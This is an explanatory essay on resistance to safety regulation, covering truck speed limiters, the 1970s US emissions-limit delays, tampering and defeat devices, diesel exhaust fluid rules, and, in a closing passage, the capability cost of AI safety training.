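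British officials told Kuzeljevich that the motorway accident rate for heavy goods vehicles fell by 34% between 1991, before limiters were compulsory, and 2002. For articulated trucks, all of which had limiters by then, it fell by 42%. But the officials acknowledged that brakes, roads and congestion also changed over those eleven years. The figures also don't include cars for comparison.

### Costs, engines and competition from vans

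Hauliers who spoke to Transport & Mobility Leuven saw limiters mainly as a way to save money. Their fuel use became more predictable, their tyres and brakes lasted longer, and they reported no major increase in travel times. Some Danish companies set their limiters at 85 km/h instead of 90 to save more fuel.

The rule doesn't seem to have led truck makers to fit smaller engines. Hauliers still wanted to climb steep roads at the maximum speed with a full load. Italy's transport ministry noticed that engines had become more powerful and suggested that owners might be trying to keep up their average speed. If so, they were making up on hills some of the time they lost to the limiter on flat roads, although engines were also improving for other reasons.

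Owners of small trucks could also avoid the limiter by buying a van of up to 3.5 tonnes, which doesn't need one. Europe's van fleet grew by 60% between 1995 and 2010, while its fleet of light trucks grew by 25%, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment. The evaluation found no clear evidence that limiters had caused the shift. Van drivers also avoid the limits on working hours, the special licence, and the tachograph, a device that records a truck's speed and driving time, and online shopping increased demand for small deliveries.

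By 2013 there was little pressure to change the rule. Of the 17 governments that answered the evaluation's survey, 82% wanted to keep the limiter speeds for trucks and none wanted to raise them. Among the 22 other organisations that replied, including road safety groups, carmakers and hauliers' associations, 59% wanted no change and 5% wanted higher speeds. There was also little enthusiasm for stricter rules. The evaluation estimated that lowering the cap to 80 km/h for trucks and 90 km/h for buses would prevent another 5% of fatal accidents involving heavy vehicles. It estimated that intelligent speed assistance, which detects the legal limit on each road and pushes back on the accelerator pedal, would prevent about 25%, because it also works in towns and on country roads. None of the governments that wanted such a system on all commercial vehicles chose a version that drivers could not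 override.

### The exemption for electric vans

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the speed limiter rule, which applies to them only because their batteries are so heavy. The Commission argued that the cost of the limiter puts off customers, many of them small businesses, making it harder for manufacturers to meet their carbon dioxide targets.

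It expected little harm to safety. New vans have driver assistance systems that did not exist in 2002, including intelligent speed assistance, and drivers using an ordinary car licence for these vans must have held it for at least two years. But drivers can override speed assistance, which they can't legally do with a limiter. A 4.25-tonne van has 21% more kinetic energy than a 3.5-tonne van at the same speed, and either van has more than twice as much at 130 km/h as at 90 km/h. The exemption would treat electric and diesel vans equally by giving up some protection. The EU could instead have required limiters on both.

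Transport & Mobility Leuven had favoured that second option in 2013 as a way to reduce emissions. It estimated that a cap of 100 km/h for vans would cut their carbon dioxide emissions outside towns by 4% to 5% and their fatal accidents by about 5%. Only 29% of the governments in its survey supported limiters for goods vans. The exemption was still not law at the start of December 2026.

### American fleets that limited their own trucks

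The United States has never required limiters, but many companies use them, so researchers can compare fleets with and without them. Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues (2012), in *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations*, made this comparison for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking. They collected records of 15,866 crashes from 20 fleets for 2007 to 2009. Reviewers who didn't know which fleets had limiters picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. To qualify, a crash had to happen on a road with a speed limit of at least 60 mph and be of a suitable type, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead. About 15% qualified.

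Trucks without limiters had 1.94 times as many of these crashes as trucks with them, after adjustment for fleet size and differences between fleets. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.49, so the true ratio could be close to one or above three. The interval was wide because the study had few fleets, and no more than seven of them operated without limiters.

The companies had chosen for themselves whether to use limiters, which could bias the result. A company that limits its trucks may also train its drivers better, check on them more often and dismiss the reckless ones. Its trucks would then crash less even if the limiter did nothing. Hanowski and colleagues replied that a good safety culture should reduce crashes of every kind, yet the two groups' overall crash rates did not differ significantly. Their averages across fleets, in crashes per 100 trucks a year, were:

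| | With limiters | Without limiters |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a limiter might affect | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| All crashes | 11.2 | 9.1 |

Their reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. A company worried about speeding might also take other measures against it, and those would mainly reduce the same crashes that limiters affect. The table also suggests the fleets did different work. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 9.6 other crashes per 100 trucks with limiters and 6.2 without. A fleet that spends more time in towns would show the same pattern, with more minor collisions and fewer at high speed. The study counted trucks, not miles driven, so it can't rule this out. Its result is encouraging, but the limiters may account for only part of the difference.

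### Ontario's mandate

A law that covers every truck avoids most of this problem, because careful and careless companies both have to obey. Since January 2009, Ontario and Quebec have required most heavy trucks to have a limiter set to no more than 105 km/h, slightly above Ontario's motorway limit of 100. Plonka and colleagues compared Ontario's collisions in the three years before 2009 with those in the three years after it. They measured how often police blamed speeding, as a share of all the drivers whom police considered at fault on roads with a limit of 100 km/h:

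| | 2006 to 2008 | 2010 to 2012 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) | −73% |
| Other drivers | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) | −30% |

The difference is statistically significant but concerns very few drivers. If the share of truck drivers blamed for speeding had fallen at the same rate as everyone else's, police would have blamed about 28 truck drivers after the law instead of 11. That is 17 fewer in three years, when more than 8,000 truck drivers were in collisions on these roads. The limiter may also have made other collisions less severe, but the study had too few cases to examine fatal crashes separately.

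Police judgement could explain some of the change. Overdrive's *Crash data before and after the Ontario province's speed limiter mandate* notes that officers know the law limits trucks and not cars. They may have become less likely to write "speed too fast" after a truck crash, even if trucks were going as fast as before. The data could also understate the effect of limiters, because many large fleets were already limiting their trucks before 2009 and the law could change only how the rest behaved.

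The evidence that the law changed speeds is better. In a roadside survey of 1,139 trucks in the winter of 2015 to 2016, 79.5% were travelling at 105 km/h or less, and 105 was the most common speed. Of 47 large buses, which weren't required to have limiters, 92% were going faster than 105, most often at 112. The samples weren't random and the bus sample was very small, but the difference between them is large.

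### Bunching, slow overtaking and lost time

Drivers complained that limiters made traffic more dangerous. When trucks all have nearly the same top speed, they collect in long lines and take a long time to pass each other. Europeans call these slow overtaking attempts elephant races. To overtake safely, a truck has to gain about 100 metres on the one in front, counting the length of both vehicles and the gaps between them. A truck doing 90 km/h takes six minutes and 9 km of road to pass one doing 89. At 100 km/h, it would take about half a minute and less than a kilometre.

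Small differences between vehicles made the problem worse. In Britain, older trucks could still do 60 mph when newer ones had to stay at 56. The head of one haulage firm told Commercial Motor that a driver who had just been overtaken would often roll downhill to catch up and then get stuck in the middle lane. A former truck driver told Kuzeljevich that trucks with limiters driving nose to tail were more likely to pile up after an accident, and that he had quit mainly because of limiters.

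A simulation for Canada's transport department gave some support to these complaints. According to Transport & Mobility Leuven, a cap of 105 km/h in the simulation reduced an index of crash risk by 16% on average when traffic flowed freely. The benefit shrank as traffic and the share of trucks increased, and on nearly full roads the extra lane changes and merging made driving less safe. Some governments restricted overtaking by trucks. Denmark banned it on certain stretches of motorway or at certain times, and Britain kept trucks with limiters out of the outside lane.

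Ontario's records give little support to two other objections, that cars will run into the back of slower trucks and that truck drivers will speed on smaller roads to make up the lost time. On roads with a limit of 100 km/h, the share of heavy trucks in collisions that had been struck from behind was 10.0% before the law and 10.5% afterwards, while the share for other vehicles rose more, from 18.6% to 21.3%. On roads with a limit of 80 km/h, the share of at-fault truck drivers whom police blamed for speeding fell from 1.4% to 0.6%, although the numbers were again small, with nine such drivers after the law. The Transportation Research Board's *Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* describes an American survey in which 88% of respondents thought drivers were probably speeding on smaller roads to make up time.

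### Tampering

Drivers and companies found ways to defeat speed limiters. Johan De Mol, a researcher at the University of Ghent, surveyed 1,050 drivers and 67 transport companies in the mid-2000s. Kuzeljevich reports that 19% of the truck drivers and 17% of the bus drivers had manipulated their limiters. In 30% of these cases, drivers said the company had made it possible. The companies said tampering was possible in 7% of their vehicles. Drivers had reasons to hide an offence, so the true figures may have been higher.

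Officials usually reported fewer problems with tampering. Of the governments that answered the European evaluation's survey, only Hungary mentioned manipulation as a problem in applying the rule. In Britain, the Freight Transport Association analysed tachograph records for many hauliers, and it told Commercial Motor in 1997 that routine tampering would have shown up in those records but hadn't. But in the same article, a police adviser described devices on the market that corrupted the speed signal and could switch off both the limiter and the tachograph. A driver using one would have left no trace in the records. At the time, the annual vehicle test checked the limiter only visually.

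Ontario's experience shows that drivers can still cheat electronic limiters, which were meant to make tampering harder. De Mol thought they did make it harder, and Hanowski and colleagues wrote that they had eased the problem. The engine's computer works out the truck's speed from how fast its parts are turning, using the tyre size and gear ratio stored in its memory. If someone enters false values, the computer can underestimate the truck's speed. An 8% error would let a truck with a limiter set to 105 km/h reach 113, while an inspector who plugged in a reader would still see 105.

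From August 2014 to August 2015, inspectors checked the limiters of 496 trucks from Ontario and Quebec that they had stopped for speeding. They found the legal setting of 105 km/h on 48% and a higher one on 23%. Another 28% gave no reading, perhaps because someone had blocked it, and the remaining drivers refused the check. Plonka and colleagues treated all the drivers with a legal setting as deliberate cheats. That may be too harsh, since a properly limited truck can pass 105 km/h downhill, but more than half of these drivers were going 110 to 114 km/h, just below the 115 at which the law presumes that the limiter isn't working. Because inspectors checked only trucks caught speeding, the sample is a poor guide to how many truck drivers cheat overall. In the roadside survey, only about a fifth of trucks were going faster than 105 km/h, which gives a rough upper limit.

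### Large fleets and owner-drivers

Large companies often limited their trucks' speed voluntarily, and then asked for a law requiring limiters. Surveys in 2007 and 2008 found that 60% to 63% of American fleets used limiters, and Hanowski and colleagues put the figure at 75% to 80%. Most limiters were set between 62 and 70 mph. In the Transportation Research Board survey, almost 96% of respondents said limiters did not harm safety or productivity, and 76% said they improved fuel economy.

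In 2006 the Canadian Trucking Alliance asked for limiters set to no more than 105 km/h on every heavy truck in the country, including foreign ones, according to Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) petitioned for a US rule the same year. Its president, Bill Graves, said the aim was to save lives, as Overdrive's *FMCSA study* reported in 2012. The fleets also had a commercial motive, because a mandate would remove faster rivals' advantage in delivery times without affecting companies that already limited their trucks.

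Those rivals were often drivers who owned one or two trucks. De Mol found that such owners tended to oppose limiters because they competed on price and hoped to stay in business by driving faster and for longer. But many drivers in the same survey liked the limiter because it let them drive at a safe speed without their company punishing them for late deliveries. The cap helped them because it also applied to everyone else, so no employer could expect them to drive faster.

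The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents American drivers who own their trucks, fought limiters in Canada as well. It backed Gene Michaud, an Ontario driver whom officials had charged in 2009 for having a limiter set at 109.4 km/h. Michaud argued that the law endangered him by making his truck slower than surrounding traffic, and a justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012. A higher court reversed the decision the next year, after accepting new evidence that included the American fleet study. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case in 2016.

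### The failed American mandate

In September 2016, ten years after the ATA's petition, FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed requiring limiters on new trucks and buses above 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of NHTSA and FMCSA's Speed Limiting Devices NPRM* (2022) describes possible limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph. Companies operating across state lines would have had to keep the limiters working for as long as the vehicle was in service.

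The agencies never chose between the three speeds, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Abandons Speed Limiter Proposals for Heavy Trucks*. CCJ's *Speed limiter mandate gets the axe* (2025) reports that the first Trump administration shelved the proposal and FMCSA revived it in 2022. Both agencies formally withdrew it on 24 July 2025. In the notice, quoted in Fleet Maintenance's *DOT officially halts speed limiter mandate* (2025), they cited "significant policy and safety concerns" and gaps in the data that left the costs and benefits uncertain. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote on social media, "We want D.C. bureaucrats OUT of your trucks," according to Trucking Dive.

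The data were thin, but they were no better in Europe when the Council acted in 1992. How much each rule would have reduced trucks' legal speed probably mattered more. Europe's cap was at or above the legal limit for trucks in most countries, and Ontario's was 5 km/h above it. By contrast, 23 American states had raised the limit on their rural Interstates to 70 or 75 mph after Congress repealed the national limit. On many of those roads, a 65 mph cap would have kept trucks below their legal limit and slower than the cars around them. Owner-drivers had more to lose than in Europe, and the large fleets that wanted lower speeds could set their own limiters without a mandate.

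## How makers and owners resisted emissions rules

American carmakers publicly fought the 1975 emissions limits with requests for delay, a lawsuit and newspaper advertisements, and gained five or six extra years to meet them. Some makers also cheated, and many owners disabled the emissions controls on their cars. Court and agency records cover the public fight well, but they include only the cheating that somebody discovered.

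### Asking for an extra year

The industry resisted exhaust controls before Congress passed the 1970 law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay the technology, and the companies settled. In January 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented a paper to fellow engineers titled "We've done the job". According to *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016), Heinen argued that exhaust was less of a health problem than people thought. He put the national cost of further cuts in emissions at $10 billion and expected them to worsen fuel economy.

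The law allowed manufacturers to apply for a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused all five applications in May, and the four American companies went to court.

The appeals court's opinion, by Judge Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, describes how thin the evidence was. EPA had data from 500 test vehicles. Only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and no car had covered the 50,000 miles for which the limits applied. EPA therefore predicted what cars would emit at that age:

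emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

EPA predicted a Ford's hydrocarbon emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by 0.80, thus assuming that the car would get cleaner as it aged. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. If a car emitted 0.40 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor would put it at 0.32 at 50,000 miles, within the limit of 0.41, while the academy's would put it at 1.0. GM had hardly tested the best type of catalyst, so EPA estimated its cars' emissions from their untreated exhaust, assuming that converters tested mainly on Fords would clean it equally well.

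In February 1973 the court told EPA to decide again. Its main reason was that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. New cars already polluted much less than uncontrolled ones, so another year at about the same level would add little pollution. Wrongly refusing the delay could disrupt an industry that, by one senator's estimate, one in seven American jobs depended on.

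An EPA official had argued against delaying the limits. If nobody could meet them in 1975, the agency could relax them then, but it could hardly tighten them again after a needless delay. Leventhal replied that relaxing them late would punish whichever company had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM at the time. If GM failed, the government would probably lower the standard for everyone, and Ford would already have built factories for cleaner cars that drove worse than GM's. Ford would then have a less attractive product because of its technical lead, which usually helps a company profit from a better one.

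### What the court would let buyers lose

EPA had told the companies that a narrower range of performance was no reason for delay, as long as the industry could meet "basic demand" for new cars. Leventhal was inclined to agree, even if buyers had fewer models and engines to choose from. He wrote that the "driving preferences of hot rodders" should not "outweigh the goal of a clean environment". But EPA had to estimate basic demand and explain whether factories could switch to the cleaner models fast enough to meet it.

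The court was more protective of vehicles that needed power for their work. International Harvester made light trucks and other vehicles that hauled heavy loads and towed trailers. These vehicles needed more engine power than a car at any given speed, which made their exhaust hotter. EPA answered that the company had to change how its vehicles performed. Leventhal objected that a redesign would make them unable to do the jobs people bought them for, and held that Congress had meant the strict limits for passenger cars only. The ruling settled the meaning of "light duty vehicles" and gave nobody a right to performance, but it spared the buyers who would have lost most.

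Leventhal also saw that a loss of performance could defeat the purpose of the law. The National Academy of Sciences expected the 1975 controls to worsen fuel economy, acceleration and drivability, with more stalling and hesitation after a cold start. If enough drivers kept their old cars to avoid this, total pollution might be higher under the 1975 limits than under the 1974 ones. Leventhal did not estimate how likely that was. Gruenspecht described the same effect nine years later, and it is now named after him.

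### Catalysts for California first

Ruckelshaus issued a new decision on 11 April 1973, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' hearing record, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). This time his staff assessed each family of engines separately and counted only the cars they were 95% confident would pass. By that test, GM could meet the original limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, and American Motors and International Harvester with 26% each. Chrysler could not be sure of meeting them with any of its cars. Together, the cars counted made up 66% of the industry's sales, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy basic demand.

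Ruckelshaus was more worried about manufacturing the catalysts. Nobody had ever mass-produced them, and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. He wrote that he might have discounted this warning if it had come only from carmakers, who wanted a delay. But two makers of catalysts or their parts gave the same warning, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

He granted the extra year, set milder limits for 1975, and made those for California strict enough to require catalysts there. The limits, in grams per mile, were:

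| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. A single national limit between the two interim limits could have put catalysts on a similar number of vehicles. But the companies with the least advanced emission controls would have had to fit catalysts to most of their cars, while those with the most advanced controls might have needed none. Under the California plan, every company had to learn to make cars with catalysts but could do so without risking its whole output.

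Almost everyone complained about the decision. Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" and that the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called it a "capitulation" to the industry. Before the decision, Nader had argued in a column, *The California Emission Experiment*, that the companies proposed a Californian trial without consulting the state's regulators or the catalyst makers. One supplier had testified that making converters for California alone would triple or quadruple their cost, then about $50 each. Ford and GM told EPA that the trial would add no more than $45 to the price of a car.

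The delay helped Chrysler, which had prepared least. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that it spent only 10% to 16% as much on emissions research as GM and Ford did. Chrysler was smaller and had less to invest, but the industry-wide suspension still spared it the consequences of spending so little. Leventhal's fear for the technical leader was also reasonable, but he may have misidentified the leader, since EPA's figures two months after his opinion showed GM well ahead of Ford.

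### How one year became six

Leventhal had stressed that the court was not endorsing any further delay. Several followed anyway. The model years in which the full limits were due changed as follows:

| Decision | Hydrocarbons (0.41) and carbon monoxide (3.4) | Nitrogen oxides (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, April 1973 | 1976 | 1976 |
| EPA, July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
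| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 and 1981 | 1981, at 1.0 instead of 0.4 |

The reasons varied. Congress acted in 1974 because of the oil shortage. EPA acted in 1975 because tests suggested that catalysts turned the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid mist. In 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models they could not legally sell.

After the delays, the final dates were close to a goal set before the law passed. At the 1973 hearing, Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, recalled that the Nixon administration had announced the same limits in November 1969 as goals for 1980. GM's president, Edward Cole, had said then that the industry could meet them if it had enough time. Congress brought the date forward to 1975. Even with the delays, the earlier deadline led to interim limits that halved the permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1975 and brought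 catalysts into use years before 1980.

### What the companies predicted

Chrysler's advertisement of March 1973 argued that the 1975 and 1976 limits went further than health required and would not make the air significantly cleaner. Other industry statements had pointed out that plants and other natural sources emit far more of the regulated gases than cars do. EPA answered such claims in a fact sheet, which said that three-quarters of Americans lived on 1.5% of the land, where cars were also concentrated, and that more than 26 large urban areas would need further traffic restrictions even with the new limits. Ruckelshaus partly agreed with the critics about nitrogen oxides, however, and told reporters that new medical evidence made the 1976 limit look unreasonably strict.

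The industry predicted that cars would need up to 30% more fuel to meet the 1975 and 1976 emissions limits. EPA expected 1975 cars to use about as much fuel as 1973 cars, and 1976 cars to use 10% to 12% more than cars without controls. Fuel economy improved by 8% to 14% in 1975, so both forecasts were too pessimistic, the industry's by much more. But the 1975 cars had to meet only interim limits. No maker had to meet the full limits in 1976, so their effect on fuel use that year is unknown.

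The industry quoted a government price estimate of $500 a car, while EPA expected no more than about $350 by 1976. Chen and colleagues estimated that the equipment on 1981 cars cost roughly $215 to $335 in 1973 dollars. Those cars met the original limit for hydrocarbons and, unless they had waivers, the original limit for carbon monoxide, but they met a looser limit for nitrogen oxides. Chen and colleagues found that regulators generally guessed too low and carmakers too high, and that the carmakers' estimates were further off.

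Some industry forecasts were right. Henry Ford II doubted that his company could meet even the interim limits across its range without catalysts on most cars. Ruckelshaus expected only 10% of cars sold outside California to need them, but most makers used catalysts in 1975.

Ruckelshaus had told the senators that catalysts would not make cars run noticeably worse. He accepted that 1973 cars used about 7% more fuel than cars without emissions controls and had some drivability problems, but he blamed changes to the engine, since no car on sale had a catalyst yet. He also expected buyers to blame EPA for every fault in their cars, joking that "Nobody ever produced a lemon in the past." His agency calculated that air conditioning reduced fuel economy by 9%, slightly more than the emissions controls did. Over 60% of buyers chose it, so drivers would evidently accept a loss of that size when they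 benefited from it themselves.

### The engines from Honda and Mazda

Honda was one of two Japanese companies that weakened the claim that nobody could meet the 1975 limits. Its stratified-charge engine lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, whose flame then ignited a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder, which a spark alone might not have lit. The lean mixture had enough air to burn the fuel completely, and it burned at a lower temperature, which limited nitrogen oxides. Honda therefore needed no catalyst and avoided much of the difficulty other makers had with changes that reduced one pollutant but increased another.

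Toyo Kogyo, which made Mazda cars, used a rotary engine, in which a three-sided rotor turning inside a chamber replaces the pistons. The engine produced little nitrogen oxide but left a lot of fuel unburned. Toyo Kogyo burned off this fuel in a thermal reactor, an insulated chamber that kept the exhaust hot while a pump added air.

Ruckelshaus found that both Japanese engines, and small diesels, could meet the 1975 limits. The Japanese success showed that companies could meet the limits if they were willing to change the engine itself, which Detroit had been reluctant to do. But it did not show that Detroit could meet the deadline, because American companies could have replaced only a fraction of their engines in two years.

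Senator Jennings Randolph worried that heavy spending on catalysts would lock the industry into second-best technology. Ruckelshaus said this was entirely possible, but he trusted the market to reward a better engine sooner than Congress could. Honda sold its engine successfully in small cars. Mazda's rotary engine used a lot of fuel, and the oil shortage that began later in 1973 badly damaged the company's American sales. The piston engine with a catalyst became the standard, and by the 1980s it could meet the limits without a serious loss of performance.

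### Why owners removed the controls

Leventhal had noticed another weakness in EPA's case. The agency assumed that cars would get regular maintenance to keep their emissions low, and he asked whether ordinary drivers would pay for it. They had little reason to, and some had a reason to do the reverse. An owner gains by disabling a control if

V + R > C + pF

where V is the value of the performance regained, R is the saving in running costs, C is the cost of doing the work, and p is the chance of a fine of size F. The original price of the device is missing because the owner has already paid it and can't recover it by disconnecting a hose.

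Suppose a mechanic charges $50 to disable a car's emissions device, and the owner faces a 2% chance of a $500 fine, for an expected cost of $60. An owner who would pay $100 for a car that doesn't hesitate comes out $40 ahead. If the device had instead added $300 to the car's price without affecting how it ran, the same owner would spend $60 to disable it and gain nothing. Buyers can resist a loss of performance for as long as the car lasts, but they can resist a higher price only before the sale.

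In the 1970s, owners could save fuel by tampering with emissions controls. Fleming and Campbell's 1976 cars went 8.6% further on a gallon after they removed the controls and retuned the engines. Most owners also risked little, because federal law did not forbid private individuals to tamper with their own cars until 1990. EPA inspected samples of vehicles from the late 1970s and found tampering on roughly one in five. The true share was probably higher, because drivers could usually refuse an inspection and those who had tampered had the most reason to refuse.

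Many owners also put leaded petrol in cars that had catalysts. These cars had a narrow filler pipe that only the unleaded nozzle fitted, but drivers could widen the pipe or use a funnel. EPA's surveys in the early 1980s found signs of leaded petrol use in more than a tenth of the cars that needed unleaded. Owners did this partly to save a few cents per gallon and partly to reduce engine knock, since leaded petrol often had a higher octane rating.

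Leaded gasoline ruined the catalyst without the driver noticing. Carmakers had testified in 1973 that a car with a failed catalyst ran just as before, and Chrysler had added that it sometimes ran better. Because pollution control was separate from performance, drivers had little reason to remove the catalyst, but they also had no reason to look after it.

### Defeat devices

Makers could restore performance at the factory by fitting a defeat device, which is hardware or software that turns emissions control down outside the official test. Nader accused the four big American companies of fitting them to 1973 models, in a column that gave no evidence. That year EPA ordered several makers, including Ford, GM, Chrysler and Toyota, to stop using switches that turned off some controls in cold weather. The official test took place at room temperature, so the switches didn't affect the results. The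 companies denied that the switches were meant to evade the rules. In the same period, Volkswagen paid $120,000 for failing to tell EPA about similar switches.

Computers let makers control more precisely when an engine polluted more than it did in the official test. Some Cadillacs of the early 1990s tended to stall when the driver turned on the heating or air conditioning, so GM added a chip that fed the engine extra fuel at those times. This raised carbon monoxide emissions to as much as three times the limit, but the increase didn't show up in EPA's test, which was run with the air conditioning off. In 1995 GM agreed to recall about 470,000 cars as part of a settlement worth nearly $45 million. Three years later, seven makers of truck engines settled charges over 1.3 million diesels whose software saved fuel on the motorway by allowing higher nitrogen oxide emissions than in the test.

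Volkswagen went further, using software that detected official tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Johnson describes this as a choice to put what the company thought its customers wanted ahead of the emissions rules, since controls on nitrogen oxides had always involved trade-offs with performance and fuel economy. The company sold almost 500,000 of these cars in the United States from model year 2009 until EPA exposed the scheme in 2015.

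Regulators learned of the Volkswagen case because university researchers measured exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software could not detect that the car was being tested. The Cadillac and Volkswagen devices had both been on sale for at least four years when the government acted. Some other devices were probably never discovered, especially from years when nearly all testing was done in laboratories. In all of these cases except perhaps the early switches, the maker was trying to avoid something customers would have noticed, such as stalling or a higher fuel bill.

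### Diesel trucks that cut their own power

Modern diesel trucks clean their exhaust in a way that barely affects engine performance. A pump sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other environmental groups put the cost of the fluid at $3.50 a gallon, with each gallon enough for about 50 gallons of diesel.

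EPA had advised against this technology in 2001, when it set the limits that led to its use. The agency warned that running out of urea "would not normally affect driveability", so operators could save money by leaving the tank empty. Engine makers chose it anyway. EPA's solution was to have the engine reduce its own power or top speed if the driver ignores a series of warnings, until somebody refills the tank or repairs the system. The rule deliberately reduces performance, but only for trucks whose emissions controls have stopped working.

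A truck's computer can't always distinguish an empty diesel exhaust fluid tank from a broken sensor, so a driver who has bought the fluid can still lose power far from a workshop. School Transportation News reported that trucks slowed to 5 mph within four hours of running out of fluid, and that EPA called the results "catastrophic" for freight, farming and construction.

EPA began to soften the rule in August 2025 with guidance that let makers reprogram existing vehicles to lose power later and more gradually. Todd Spencer, president of the owner-drivers' association OOIDA, told Heavy Duty Trucking that this would save truckers from parking for long periods "simply because of a false alarm". In February 2026 the agency asked manufacturers for data on failures. The warranty data suggested that faulty sensors caused many of the power cuts, according to CDLLife's *EPA removes DEF sensor requirement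 in move to save truckers and farmers* (2026). EPA stopped requiring the sensors on 27 March. In July the engine maker Cummins released software that gives operators more time to fix a fault, according to Truck News' *Cummins updates DEF calibrations to reduce unnecessary truck downtime* (2026).

The Small Business Administration estimated that the March guidance would save Americans $13.79 billion a year, according to Overdrive's *Trump, EPA, Congress hope to save truckers billions with Diesel Liberation Act*. EPA expects its much wider proposal of July 2026 to save less, $12 billion in total, although the two figures cover different sets of vehicles.

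The July proposal would end the power cuts for new engines. Drivers would get warning lights or sounds instead and could keep driving until they can "safely address the problem" (EPA, 2026). The agency also asked whether makers should be able to remove the cuts from vehicles already in use. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), a fact sheet, estimates savings of up to $6,000 per new truck and says the proposal keeps nearly 90% of the nitrogen oxide reduction from the rule it amends.

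NRDC and its partners object that EPA never estimated how many drivers would stop buying the fluid. They calculate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without it, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles would rise by 21% to 38% between 2027 and 2055. That implies that a truck without fluid emits about 12 to 20 times as much as the average one, so a rule that nearly everyone obeys can still fail. The groups oppose the proposal, and they chose the 2% as an illustration, not a forecast.

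They also criticize EPA for using research on seat-belt reminders to argue that warnings would be enough. Unlike buckling a seat belt, which protects the driver, refilling the tank mostly protects other people's lungs. The stronger argument for change is that the power cuts punished drivers who had obeyed the rule. More reliable sensors and longer warnings would solve much of that problem and still give drivers a reason to buy the fluid.

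Many diesel enthusiasts had hoped EPA would let them remove the emissions equipment altogether, but the proposal would not allow this, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *EPA Rolls Back DEF Rules After Months of Diesel Delete Buzz*. In mid-November 2026, with the 2027 model year about to begin, fleets were still waiting for the final rule, as Clark (2026) noted in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

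## What safety measures cost AI models in capability

Safety training has lowered AI models' reasoning test scores by anywhere from nothing measurable to two-thirds, depending largely on the method. The largest drops came from crude methods applied to research models, and newer methods avoid much or all of the loss. The Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced one ability by removing cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Usage data are only indirect evidence of whether customers mind such losses.

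### Three kinds of alignment tax

Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the capability penalty, measured against an unaligned version of the model. The development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a newly trained model safe enough to release.

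Buyers would notice only the first as lost performance. The development tax reaches them, if at all, as a higher price. Leike roughly guessed that turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that followed instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. A delay leaves buyers with an older model for a while. The work on GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and Leike thought the company could later do the same work in three.

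Leike also suggested measuring the performance tax in computing. Suppose an aligned model gets more questions wrong than the unaligned version, but catches up if it makes two attempts at each question and keeps the better one. It then needs twice the computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of the questions and one at the rest, the extra computing comes to 30%. (Leike's figure for this case is 40%, which seems to count the first attempt as well.)

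Having a model attempt a task several times and choosing the best answer can make up for lost performance, but it costs more money. Carmakers did something similar around 1970, when they fitted larger engines to maintain acceleration and drivers paid for the extra fuel. Repeated attempts work only if they make a good answer more likely and there is some way to tell which answer is best.

### What crude safety training cost

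In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their main example was s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which its developers had made by training an ordinary model on worked solutions to problems. Huang and colleagues then trained it for safety on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. In one version of the data, DirectRefusal, the same short piece of reasoning came before every refusal. The other version, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning written for each question.

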